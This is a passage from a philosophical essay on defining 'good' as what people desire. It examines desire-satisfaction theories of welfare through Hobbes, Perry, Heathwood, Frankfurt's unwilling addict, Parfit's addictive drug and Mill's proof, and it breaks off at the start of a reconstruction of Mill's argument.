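# Defining "good" as what people desire, and the problem of desires that reflection rejects

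## What it means to define good by desire, and how desires go wrong

Desire theories of value hold that things are good because somebody wants them. Rival theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they care about them. Plato and Augustine raised versions of the desire theory to reject them, and it won a large following only in the twentieth century, perhaps most of all among economists. It now has many defenders as a theory of welfare. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives its simplest form, in which getting what we want is what is good in itself for us, and wanting something that doesn't happen is what makes our lives go worse.

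People often want things that turn out badly for them, which is the obvious problem with defining "good" as what people desire. How serious the problem is depends on what the theory claims and on what went wrong with the desire, and explaining either one requires some terminology.

### Desire, preference and two kinds of good

A desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about and usually makes that thing attractive to them. A preference is a desire for one thing more than another, and it can exist with very little attraction. For example, a patient can prefer a filling to an extraction and look forward to neither. In this literature, satisfaction is a fact about the world, not a feeling. If a woman wants her brother's operation to succeed, its success satisfies her desire at once, even if she is still waiting for news. Most desire theorists give more weight to stronger desires.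 Heathwood notes that they agree less about whether it matters how long a person has held them.

People desire some things for their own sake (intrinsic desires) and others as a means to something else (instrumental desires). Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip coming. She has to cancel the trip, so when it snows, she gets what she wanted but doesn't benefit. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only intrinsic desires. But this seems to exclude some desires whose satisfaction benefits the person. A father may want to see A's on his son's report card only for what good marks lead to, yet when the A's arrive, they still seem good for the father.

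Philosophers make the same distinction about value. Money is good for what it buys, and much of what it buys is good only for what it leads to. The usual argument is that this chain must end in something good for its own sake, and desire theories are accounts of what that is.

The word "good" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* lists "She is good for him" alongside "It is good that you came". The first concerns his welfare, or what makes his life go better, and the second concerns what is good without qualification, which philosophers call "good simpliciter". An inheritance can be good for the nephew who gets it even though it is bad, all things considered, that the money did not go to the hospital. One proposal is that unqualified good is the sum of what is good for each person. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued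 that there is no unqualified good to explain, because sentences that seem to be about it are shorthand for claims about what is good for someone.

A definition by desire fits "good for" best, since what is good for a person then depends on that person's desires. Anyone who extends the definition to what is good without qualification has to say whose desires count and what happens when they conflict.

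### Three claims in one slogan

Put the slogan "good is what people desire" in its most exact form, for a person S and a thing x:

x is good for S if and only if S desires x.

Philosophers have had at least three different reasons for asserting a sentence like this, and the reasons commit them to different things.

One reading is that "good for S" means the same as "desired by S", just as "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man". Someone who said "I want it, but it isn't good for me" would then be contradicting himself. People often say this and seem to make sense, so the claim looks weak as a report of ordinary English. Some definitions, however, are proposals about how to use a word in future. Heathwood recounts that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made one in his 1926 essay on probability, where he used "goods" to mean only the things a person ultimately desires. The Stanford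 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* calls a more ambitious proposal of this sort a reforming definition, one that captures what people ought to mean. Showing that people currently use the word differently does not refute such a proposal, but a critic can still object that it drops something people needed the old word for.

Another reason concerns properties instead of words. Chemists discovered that "water" and "H2O" refer to the same thing, even though the two terms differ in meaning. A philosopher can likewise hold that being good for someone is the same property as being an object of that person's desire, and that this is a finding about goodness that reflection on the English word could not reveal. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) set the terms of the debate, separated the question "What is goodness?" from "What things are good?" His critics point out that he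 took an answer to the first question to require two terms with the same meaning, and so missed the possibility that terms with different meanings refer to the same property.

The last reason is a claim about welfare, that what benefits people is what they desire. It answers Moore's other question and need not include an account of what goodness is. Someone could believe that goodness is a property no science will ever detect and also that satisfied desires are the only things that have it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds a condition for this claim to count as a proper theory: the desire must be what makes the thing good for the person. It isn't enough for people's desires to match what is good for them, as a reliable thermometer's reading matches the temperature.

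The claim about meaning brings the claim about properties with it, and the claim about properties, as Heathwood observes, implies a version of the desire theory of welfare. Nothing follows in the other direction. A critic who shows that "good" does not mean "desired" has therefore left two theories standing. A critic who produces a thing that somebody desires and that is not good for them has hit all three, because all three need the displayed sentence to be true. (Ramsey's kind of stipulation escapes, at the price of no longer being about what most people were asking.)

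### Hobbes, Spinoza and the attraction for naturalists

Hobbes (1651) writes in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions, Commonly Called the Passions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*, that small motions begin inside a man before he walks or speaks. When these motions tend toward something that causes them, they are appetite or desire. The object of a man's desire is what "he for his part calleth good", and nothing is good "simply and absolutely". Hobbes did not expect men to agree about what is good. A man's body is always changing, so the same things cannot always stir the same appetites in him, and still less can all men desire the same thing. Because Hobbes writes about what men *call* good, he seems to be making the claim about meaning, but Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, read him as giving a theory of a person's good.

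In *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza argued that we judge a thing good because we desire it, reversing the common-sense view that we desire it because we judge it good. He also observed, at the start of the book's fourth part, that people in the grip of emotion often see what is better for them but are compelled to follow what is worse. If desire settles what a person judges good, it is not obvious what these people see when they see that something is better.

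Defining "good" as what people desire appeals to naturalists, who hold that facts about value are the kind of facts the sciences can study. Many philosophers have found objective values peculiar, and it is hard to say how anyone would find out about them. Desires are much less mysterious, since people report them and act on them, and economists can put prices on them. Heathwood describes how the economist A. C. Pigou, who believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness, wanted to relate it to a measure in money and saw that he could do so only through desires and aversions. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. Outside economics, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry defined value very generally as any object of any interest.

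One argument for the view does not depend on naturalism. Peter Railton, himself a naturalist, holds that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must be something the person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by supplying things that will never appeal to them. Desiring a thing is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so Railton's requirement gives some support to defining good by desire. He includes the condition about being rational and aware, rather than requiring *actual* desire, because of cases like the following.

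### Four ways a desire can fail

A desire goes wrong, in the sense that matters here, when the person who has it would regret or reject it if they saw it and its results clearly. Desires that only other people find pointless don't count. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and such a man may still endorse this aim however long he reflects.

A desire can be mistaken in that it rests on a false belief about its object. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants the slice of cherry pie in front of him, not knowing that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Counting only intrinsic desires would exclude those that rest on a false belief about means, such as a desire to take a certain road because you wrongly believe it leads to the bakery. It would not exclude this man's desire, because he wants the pie for its own sake. He is mistaken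 about what the pie will do to him, which a doctor could easily correct.

People can also desire something because they mispredict how they will respond to it. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unsatisfying and doomed. Her mistake could be classed as a false belief, since incompatibility is a fact too, but even if she had known him for years and could describe his temper, habits and plans accurately, she could still be wrong about what living with him would be like. More facts about him would not correct her, because her mistake is about her own future responses. Psychologists call predictions of this kind affective forecasting. Sidgwick had this distinction in mind when he considered defining a person's good as what the person would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional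 as well as intellectual". People can also fail to desire something they would enjoy. Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it, and his indifference hardly shows that he would get nothing from eating it.

A desire can also go wrong because satisfying it frustrates other desires. Suppose the man in the pie example knows all about his allergy. He also knows exactly how good the pie will taste and how wretched he will feel tomorrow, when he was hoping to go hiking. He eats it, and it is as good as he expected. His beliefs and forecasts were all accurate, but satisfying this desire frustrated several others, some of which he did not yet feel.

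Heathwood thinks a theory of actual, uncorrected desires can handle both this and the man who didn't know about his allergy in the same way. On his view, eating the pie was good *in itself* for the man but bad for him *all things considered*, because it frustrated his later desires. This is a strong reply, and it spares the theorist from guessing what the man would want if he knew everything. But it assumes some way of judging what is good for someone overall. A theorist can total the satisfactions and frustrations across a life, or ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The answers may differ, since a person may prefer a life in which their preferences are less satisfied.

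Finally, a person can be fully informed about a desire and still disown it. The standard case comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Rostbøll (2004) sets out in detail in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt calls a stronger kind of second-order desire a "second-order volition", which is wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

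Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug, hates the craving, and does not want to act on it. He takes the drug anyway, and can meaningfully say that the force making him take it is not his own. Frankfurt compared him with a willing addict, who is glad of his addiction, and with an addict he called a wanton, who has no view about which of his desires prevails. All three want the drug and get it, so a theory based only on first-order desires cannot distinguish them. Adding information would not help either, because the unwilling addict may already know everything relevant about the drug, including its pharmacology and, from long experience, what the next dose will be like.

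Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, gives grounds for thinking that we understate the matter if we say only that the dose is bad for the addict on balance, because it frustrates his desire to be free of the craving. He argues that a desire gives a person a problem to settle, whether to accept the desire or shut it out, rather than a reason to act. He imagines being struck, out of nowhere, by a desire to kill the son he loves. On the balancing view, he has a weak reason to kill his son, which much stronger reasons override. Frankfurt finds that preposterous and says he has no reason to do it at all.

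His subject is reasons and not goodness, but one more premise connects them. These three statements cannot all be true:

1. Satisfying any desire is, in itself, to some degree good for the person who has it.
2. A person always has some reason to do what is to some degree good for them.
3. The father has no reason whatever to shoot.

Anyone who defines a person's good by actual desires accepts the first claim, and the second is hard to give up. So they must deny the third and accept that there is a faint, heavily outweighed reason. Apart from the horror of the case, Frankfurt's support for the third claim is his view that reasons come from goals and that a desire becomes a goal only when the person identifies with it, which his opponents do not accept. The case probably persuades people who already doubted that every urge counts, and it leaves a determined defender of actual desires with an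 uncomfortable but consistent position.

A further question is why the second-order desire should have authority. Gary Watson asked whether a person could be a wanton about second-order desires too, simply finding them in his head as he finds the craving. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question about that desire. Frankfurt conceded that being of a higher order is not enough to give a desire authority. He proposed that the person settles the matter by a decision, and later that it is enough for the person to be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning he has no interest in changing it. Rostbøll objects that this comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton, and that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

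In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) doubts that people are responding to whether a desire is first-order or second-order. He describes Sandra, who desperately wants heroin and wishes she did not. Many people regard her craving as no part of her true self. He then reverses the case and concludes that second-order desires are not what matters. Suppose he is right, and people side with the part of Sandra that wants to quit because they already think quitting is the better life. Then a definition of what is good for her based on "the desires she does not disown" already includes a judgement about what is worth wanting.

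## Value as the object of any interest, and how bad consequences are counted

According to the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's theory, Sandra's craving gives heroin a positive value, and her wish to be rid of the craving gives the craving a negative one. The theory therefore doesn't need to identify which part of Sandra is her true self. Every desire counts, including the regrettable ones, and the harm they do is counted through the other desires they frustrate. This reply to the problem of bad desires requires the least revision, because it leaves the definition of "good" unchanged, and it solves more of the problem than one might expect.

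### Perry's definition and how he tests it

Perry (1954), in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, calls anything valuable when it is the object of any interest. He defines an interest as "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome". In his example, people take an interest in peace when they do certain things because they expect those things to bring peace about or to prevent it.

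Perry uses "interest" for fearing, hating and avoiding as well as for liking, hoping and wanting. The object of a positive interest is good, the object of a negative interest is bad, and a thing that leaves everyone indifferent is neither. He excludes the everyday sense in which a sudden noise is "interesting" because it makes people turn their heads, since they aren't yet for it or against it. An interest also doesn't have to be selfish. A nurse's interest in her patient's recovery is as much an interest as her interest in her wages. Desires are the main kind of positive interest, though Perry also includes enjoying something one already has.

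Perry offers a reforming definition of "value". He proposes a meaning worth adopting instead of reporting what people mean by the word, because he thinks they mean too many things by it. Such a proposal needs some control, or anyone could define "value" to mean anything. Perry accepts three controls.

The linguistic test concerns the choice of words. Most words already have a history, which makes them suitable or unsuitable for a new use. For example, nobody would seriously name a heavyweight prize fighter Rose. Perry thinks "value" passes because people already use it of both prices and duties, so it suggests whatever those have in common. To pass the formal test, a definition has to use clear concepts and avoid circularity, contradiction and scepticism. Perry calls the empirical test the crucial one. He treats his definition as a hypothesis, which has to bring out the structure in some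 body of fact, in his case the large human institutions such as law, politics, the economy, art, science and religion. The definition passes if he can use it to describe all of these systematically, as interests that combine, compete and disappear.

Success there would show that "interest" is a useful category for describing what people do in courts, churches and markets. Someone could grant this and still wonder whether "good" is the right name for whatever interests people, which is the doubt behind Moore's argument against definitions of this kind.

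### The addict, the poison and the statistician

An addict's craving illustrates the charge of circularity. Suppose we call a drug good because the addict craves it. Most people think the craving is bad and conclude that the drug is bad too. But then it seems that only *good* interests can make their objects good, so the definition of "good" uses the word it is supposed to define.

Perry answers by applying the definition twice. The drug is good because the addict craves it. The craving is itself bad, because the addict and others care about his health and so have a negative interest in the craving. The definition is not circular, because it doesn't require an interest to be good in order to give its object value.

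Perry's reply avoids the objection, but it relies on a ranking of values that he has not yet explained. He says that the value that comes from health or morals may overrule the value that comes from the craving because it occupies "higher ground", and that he has yet to examine in what sense one is superior to the other. Until he does, we know only that the addict wants the drug and that the addict and others want him not to want it. Like anyone who defines value by actual desires, Perry must also grant a faint positive value to the killing that the father in Frankfurt's example suddenly desires.

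On Perry's account, the same drug can be both good and bad. He says the two statements look contradictory only because both are incomplete, as when someone calls an object "above" and "below" without saying what it is above and below. The drug can be good for one person and bad for another. A contradiction would arise only if it both was and was not good for the same person. Interests can conflict, in that fulfilling one defeats another, but only propositions can contradict each other.

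Perry is untroubled by the charge of relativism ("and so what?"), though he prefers to call value *relational*. A man is a brother only in relation to someone else, but it is still a fact that he is one. Perry rejects the view that every statement implicitly begins "it seems to me at this moment". His definition does not imply this, because the interest that makes a thing good need not be the speaker's. In *The Object of Interest*, a later chapter of the same book, he distinguishes the person who judges from the person who is interested. A statistician can judge that bread is good for starving people without feeling hungry or even pitying them.

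In *The Definition of Value* (1914), Perry agreed with Moore that "good" cannot mean "what I, the speaker, want", because two people who disagreed about whether something was good would then be talking about different things. His solution was to let "interest" mean anybody's interest. On this definition, a doctor who detests heroin must agree that it has positive value in relation to the addict's craving. The definition does not settle what to do when people's interests conflict.

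### Why an interest that rests on a mistake still counts

On Perry's account, every interest is open to error because its object depends on what someone expects. In *The Object of Interest*, he describes a hungry animal that takes something to be food. The thing may be inedible, or the animal's efforts may fail to get it. People who love peace may act in ways that don't promote it, or relax because they wrongly believe it has come. None of these mistakes cancels the interest. The next chapter, *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, states that an interest founded on error is still "truly" an interest, and that calling its object good is no error. So the cherry pie is good in relation to the desire of the man who doesn't know he has become allergic to cherries, and a doctor's report would not make that false.

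Perry argued in 1914 that people resist the idea that any interest gives its object value because they confuse two ways in which a value can be genuine. The first is that someone really does like the thing, which for Perry is enough to give it value. The second is that the liking rests on a true belief. If a visitor to the Louvre likes the *Mona Lisa* because Leonardo painted it, its value to her is genuine in both ways. If a buyer admires some machine-made lace because she thinks it is handmade, its value to her is genuine only in the first way, and she will stop liking it when she finds out.

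Perry agrees that well-grounded values are superior, but he thinks this only means that they are greater. They last longer, because no discovery threatens them, and they tend to come with other values. If you want a medicine because you believe it will cure your cold, you get both the medicine and the cure if you are right, but only the medicine if you are wrong.

In 1914 Perry said that value consists in the *fulfilment* of interest. In 1954 he said instead that a thing has value by being an object of interest, whether or not anyone attains it, and that a house gets value from its builder's interest only while it is unbuilt. The earlier wording suits a theory of welfare better, because a life full of strong, unfulfilled wants contains many objects of interest but is not going well.

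### How Perry ranks values

To resolve the problem raised by the addict's case, Perry needs a way to say that one value is greater than another. *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation* gives seven ways to do this.

| Standard | What puts one interest or its object higher | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Someone ranks it above the alternatives | Objects of a single interest |
| Intensity | Someone cares about it more keenly | Objects of a single interest |
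| Strength | It wins the competition for a person's limited energy | One person's interests |
| Duration | It lasts longer | Anyone's interests |
| Number | There are more interests on its side | Anyone's interests |
| Enlightenment | It involves less error and more knowledge | Anyone's interests |
| Inclusiveness | It contains the other as a part | A whole and its parts, in every respect |

Enlightenment is the obvious standard for the pie. By this standard alone, the best interest would be free of error and would take in everything relevant. Perry thought it was a mistake to make this the only standard, as philosophers in effect do when they define a person's good by fully informed desires. He says that the wolf is not less intelligent than the sheep, and that evildoers often know only too well what they want and how to get it, so giving them more facts would make them better at getting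 it.

The standards can rank interests differently, and Perry sees no way of combining them. We could score an interest for intensity, duration and enlightenment and multiply the scores, but someone would first have to decide how much intensity is worth a given amount of enlightenment. Perry thinks any such weighting would be arbitrary or would bring in an outside interest.

Inclusiveness is supposed to avoid this. If one set of interests contains all of another and something more, it is greater however we measure. Perry uses this principle to rank a person's whole will above any single appetite. A hungry man who considers tomorrow's discomfort before he eats and drinks is considering his interests in light of one another, which Perry regards as the mark of a person. A person acts on each interest only after considering the others and at least partly satisfying them.

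But neither of the addict's options contains the other, so he isn't choosing between a whole and one of its parts. Taking the drug satisfies his craving but harms his health, and abstaining protects his health but leaves the craving unsatisfied. Perry himself says that sets of interests that exclude each other remain incommensurable. He could reply that health serves far more interests, because almost everything else the addict cares about depends on a working body. That is probably his real reason for ranking health higher, but it relies on counting interests, and he warns that counting them proves nothing about their total magnitude.

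Thomas Robischon raises a different difficulty in the encyclopedia entry *Perry, Ralph Barton (1876–1957)* (1967). He argues that the theory depends on everyone meaning "more inclusive and harmonious" by "better", which makes harmony an absolute standard in a theory that otherwise has none. A fanatic who would give up all his other interests for a single one evidently means something else by "better". Perry can point out that the fanatic's life fulfils fewer interests, but the fanatic already knows this.

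### The cherry pie in numbers

A more recent version of the strategy avoids the problem of seven standards by using only one of them, intensity, and by considering only one person's life. Heathwood (2005) states the simple desire theory as a sum in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Satisfying an intrinsic desire adds its strength to a person's total, and frustrating one subtracts it. The total measures how good a life, or any part of it, is for the person living it.

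Heathwood defends this theory against the argument that some desires are defective, meaning that satisfying them does not make the person better off. According to the argument, no desire would be defective if the theory were true, so the theory is false. Heathwood replies that "better off" can refer to either of two comparisons. To find out whether something is good *in itself* for someone, we compare two lives that are exactly alike except for that thing. To find out whether it is good *all things considered*, we compare the life the person would lead if it happened with the life they would lead if it did not.

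Suppose the man wants the pie with a strength of 5. Tomorrow he will want not to feel ill, with a strength of 7, and to go hiking, with a strength of 5. Eating the pie would frustrate both of tomorrow's desires, which have a combined strength of 12.

| Desire | He eats the pie | He leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| To eat the pie (5) | +5 | −5 |
| Not to feel ill (7) | −7 | +7 |
| To go hiking (5) | −5 | +5 |
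| Total | −7 | +7 |

Getting the pie was good in itself for him, as the +5 in the top row shows. Over the two days, things went badly for him, with a total of −7. Whether he should have left the pie alone for his own sake depends on what is good for him all things considered, which neither column shows by itself. Comparing the two columns puts leaving the pie ahead by 14. (If people want not to feel ill only when they do feel ill, the 7 drops out of the right-hand column and the gap shrinks to 7, but leaving the pie is still better.) If leaving the pie had led to a total of −10, eating it would have been the better choice, even with a total of −7.

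A critic may still doubt the +5, given how the evening ends. Heathwood tests this doubt by considering only what happens before the bad consequences begin. He imagines being thirsty and drinking from a river, unaware that pollution in the water will make him sick. Until the sickness starts, the life in which he drinks differs from the life in which he doesn't only in that it contains a quenched thirst instead of a parched throat. The life in which he drinks is surely better so far. He makes the same point about someone who wants to skip a dentist's appointment because they dread the drill. If they were going to die just after the appointment anyway, it would be better for them to spend their last minutes doing something else.

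These comparisons are hard to reject, and they leave the critic with a dilemma. If a defective desire is one that is bad to satisfy all things considered, the desire for the pie counts as defective under the theory. If it is one that is bad to satisfy in itself, the desire for the pie isn't defective. So the accounting handles desires that rest on a false belief. It handles desires that frustrate other desires equally well, because the table is the same for a man who knows about his allergy and eats anyway. The sum depends on what he wants and what happens, not on what he knows.

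Adding 7 and 5 makes sense only if we can measure how strong desires are, not just which is stronger. If we knew only that a man wanted his pie more than he wanted to go hiking and more than he wanted to feel well, we could not tell whether the two weaker desires together outweighed the stronger one. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, concedes that if we define strength by what a person would choose over what, we may get only a ranking.

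### Wanting what one will not want later

Sidgwick complained that the objects of our strongest desires often turn out to be "Dead Sea apples", which are dust and ashes when we bite into them. Perry likewise noticed that wealth, power and security may all lose their attraction once we have them, and he thought this a main cause of human disillusionment.

Heathwood handles these cases by adding the condition that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it while getting the thing desired. Someone who wants fame today but loses interest overnight gains nothing by becoming famous tomorrow. This condition handles many desires that rest on bad forecasts. Sobel describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart. When she stops wanting to be married to him, the marriage stops adding to her total, and each day she wants to be out of it reduces that total. Nobody has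 to work out what she would have wanted if she had foreseen this.

The same method applies to people who don't want something they would enjoy. Sobel has no desire for pineapple, so on this theory he gains nothing merely from being handed a slice. Once he tastes it, though, he wants to keep tasting it. Eating the pineapple is therefore good for him overall, because it gives him a desire and then satisfies it.

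Heathwood applies the condition to advertising as well. If a man orders a vacuum-powered haircutting machine after a late night of infomercials, he probably won't want it when it arrives, and if he can't afford it, buying it will frustrate other desires. But if he can afford it and remains pleased with it, Heathwood says that it is good for him and that we should not discount the desire just because we dislike how he came to have it. Some readers will think this too lenient, but the accounting cannot treat the origin of a desire as a defect in itself.

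This reply is less useful to someone who has yet to decide. The woman's total depends heavily on desires she does not have yet, so she cannot work it out from what she wants now. The theory gives the right verdict on her marriage, but she could have reached it in advance only by correctly forecasting her later desires, which she failed to do.

### Parfit's addictive drug

Every bad desire considered so far has had some bad consequence that could be counted against it. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case, involving a drug, in which a bad desire has none. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, takes desire theories to hold that the best thing for a person is whatever would "best fulfil" their desires throughout their life. One natural reading is that the largest total fulfilment is best. Parfit calls theories based on this reading Summative, and he uses the drug case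 to argue against them.

Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

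If the morning craving has a strength of 9 and your daily wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2, each day on the drug adds 9 to your total and subtracts 2. A year of addiction therefore leaves you 2,555 points better off. Parfit finds it implausible that he would be benefiting you, and most people would turn down his offer.

Perry's inclusiveness does no better. The rest of your day goes on as before, so the life with the drug contains all the fulfilled interests of your old life and one more. In such cases, he says, the larger set is greater on every measure. He can appeal to your dislike of the craving, but that again raises the question of how much the dislike weighs against the craving, which inclusiveness does not answer.

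The problem extends beyond drugs. On a summing theory, anyone can raise your total by giving you a desire and then satisfying it. Heathwood adapts a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman in which Lois, while showing some children around a museum, hears a visitor remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and now has a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, which nothing will frustrate. If we measure its strength by what she would give up to satisfy it, this is one of the strongest desires she will have all day, yet overhearing the remark did not greatly benefit her.

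### Preferring a whole life

Parfit himself suggests that, instead of adding up separate desires, we consider *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. On a global theory, your desire for each morning's injection does not count separately. Your preference between leading a life with the addiction and a life without it counts instead, and you can prefer the life without it even though it contains less satisfaction. On this theory, a life free of the drug is also better for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, provided that he would rather lead it.

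Many people have never formed a preference about their life as a whole, and infants and animals can't. A global theory seems to imply that nothing is good for them, which would be strange. Heathwood mentions that the theory could instead ask what they would prefer if they had such preferences, but it would then no longer appeal to what people actually want. He also reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer ask why a global preference should always override a conflicting particular desire. A person might have formed the global preference hastily or with little idea of what that life would be like from day to day.

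Although summing has a problem with the drug, it handles another case better than global preferences do. Heathwood imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you divert it onto another track, where it will kill you. You decide that their lives matter as much as yours, and you pull the lever. This is the future you most prefer of those open to you, so if the future you most prefer is the one that is best for you, as the global theory holds, your death was in your own interest and you made no sacrifice. The summing theory avoids this absurd result because it counts all the desires you would have satisfied had you lived.

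### Being drawn to something, and merely being disposed to get it

Heathwood thinks he can keep summing desires if he is more careful about which ones he includes. He argues that "want" has two senses, which is why a friend in Parfit's example can sensibly tell another, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." In the *behavioural* sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, so you want to do anything you do voluntarily. In the other sense, you want only what genuinely attracts you. A man who gives up a country walk to sit with a depressed acquaintance wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk appeals to him. On Heathwood's theory, only wants in the second sense count toward a person's good.

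This changes the verdict on the drug. As Parfit describes it, the addict doesn't look forward to the injection or enjoy it. He resembles a man the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. Neither man is attracted to what he is doing, so neither gains anything by doing it. Lois doesn't benefit either, because she can't feel anything about so remote a danger. The table for the pie still holds, because the man finds the pie attractive and will find the nausea repellent.

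The change also helps with timing. Suppose a smoker spends a month resisting constant cravings. By not smoking, he does at every moment what he most wants in the behavioural sense. On a theory that uses this sense of "want", the month would be excellent, but the smoker would rightly call it dreadful. What attracted him all month was a cigarette. If quitting is good for him, the benefit comes later.

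An opponent might say that Heathwood now excludes too much. Suppose a being pursues goals but finds nothing appealing, and wins at chess as IBM's computer Deep Blue did, without caring whether it wins. Heathwood says that winning does it no good, and he warns against picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. Attraction is also harder to measure than desire in the behavioural sense, which economists like because they can infer it from choices. Heathwood replies that a theory of welfare is no more likely to be true because it makes welfare easy to measure. He is right, but ease of measurement was a large part of what drew economists to the desire theory.

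The distinction does not solve the problem of desires that people disown. Suppose the drug does appeal to the addict, so that every morning he is drawn to the feeling it gives him, but he still wishes he were free of it. Heathwood accepts that the drug then benefits him. He says that, with no side effects and no trouble getting more, it is more like a new food or hobby that someone comes to love than like an addiction. That may be right about Parfit's harmless drug, but it is less convincing for an addict like Frankfurt's, who hates his craving.

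Heathwood objects to counting only the desires that people want to have, because nothing would then benefit animals or people who live in the moment and never reflect on their desires. Without some such rule, though, an unwilling addict's wish to be free of the drug counts like any other desire. If its strength is 4 and the craving's is 9, the craving outweighs it, even though he regards the wish as his own and the craving as something that has happened to him.

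## Whether being desired shows that a thing is desirable

Perry and Heathwood both count the unwilling addict's craving because they assume that wanting a thing gives it some value. William James thought the burden of proof fell on anyone who denied this. In a passage quoted at the front of the essay collection *Preferences*, he asks why we should not satisfy any creature's demand, however slight, for its own sake. The only disproof he can imagine is another creature that demands the opposite. The collection prints this passage beside Rawls's remark that, in matters of justice, the strength of a desire is no more a reason to satisfy it than the strength of a conviction is a reason to think it true.

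Rawls's comparison raises a difficulty for anyone who defines "good" by desire. We ordinarily distinguish what people desire from what is desirable, meaning worth desiring, so we need an argument to get from the first to the second. The most famous such argument comes from the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill.

### The first step of Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), defends the doctrine that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, that is, for its own sake. He warns that nobody can prove such a claim in the usual way. We prove that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but an ultimate end is not good because of what it leads to. He offers this instead:

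1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
2. In the same way, the sole evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it.
3. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is desirable, and is a good to that person.

Mill goes on to argue that people desire nothing for its own sake except as part of their happiness, and he moves from each person's happiness to everyone's, which raises problems of its own. The opening step doesn't depend on anything special about happiness, so if it works, it should work for whatever people want for its own sake. Mill mentions the love of money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but some people come to want it more than anything it could buy.

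The second premise claims both that desire is evidence of desirability and that there is no other evidence. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Moore's charge against Mill

Moore objected that "visible" and "desirable" are only superficially alike. "Visible" means "able to be seen", so if people see a thing, it is visible. But "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", just as "detestable" means "worth detesting". A whole town may detest a man who has done nothing to deserve it.

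D. P. Dryer, in *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), sets out Moore's answer to the suggestion that by "desirable" Mill meant "able to be desired". Mill wants to conclude that happiness is good, not just that people can desire it, so the word would have to change its meaning partway through the argument. He could not have meant "able to be desired" throughout, because he ends by claiming that the general happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake, and he obviously thinks people can desire other things, starting with their own happiness.

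Moore also accused Mill, probably wrongly, of thinking that "desirable" means "desired". As Dryer points out, Mill holds only that seeing a thing proves that it is visible, not that "visible" means "seen". Mill also wrote an essay, "Nature", against the idea that what is natural settles what ought to be, and he thought we should root out many of our natural propensities. Macleod (2013) reports in *Was Mill a Noncognitivist?* that scholars no longer take Moore's accusation seriously.

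Even if Mill does not rely on a bad definition, his inference still needs something to connect the fact that people desire happiness with the conclusion that happiness is worth desiring.

Macleod gives the philosopher Alan Ryan most of the credit for clearing Mill of the charge of fallacy. Ryan argued in the 1970s that, for Mill, "Happiness is the supreme good" is really an instruction, "Seek happiness". Instructions are neither true nor false, which would explain why Mill says that nobody can prove them. Macleod replies that if a sentence can't be true, there can't be evidence for it either, yet Mill explicitly says he is giving evidence.

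Other commentators fill the gap with the principle that nobody ought to desire what nobody can desire. Happiness passes this test because people desire it, and if they can't desire anything else for its own sake, nothing else passes. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, objects that this gives no positive reason to think that happiness is good. (The only applicant for a job may still be unfit for it.) This interpretation also doesn't match the order of Mill's text, because Mill concludes that happiness is desirable before he argues that people desire nothing else.

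### Desire as evidence of value

The most popular defence of Mill starts from his wording. He writes of the "only proof" that a thing is visible but the "sole evidence" that a thing is desirable, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests that this change matters. Evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. On this reading, Mill never claimed that "desirable" follows logically from "desired", so Moore refuted an argument that Mill did not make.

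We still need to know why a desire should be evidence of anything except the state of the person who has it. Sayre-McCord compares desiring something with seeing it as red. When a tomato looks red to you, you have some reason to believe that it is red. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, combines suggestions from several scholars into a single argument:

1. If we desire a thing, it appears desirable to us.
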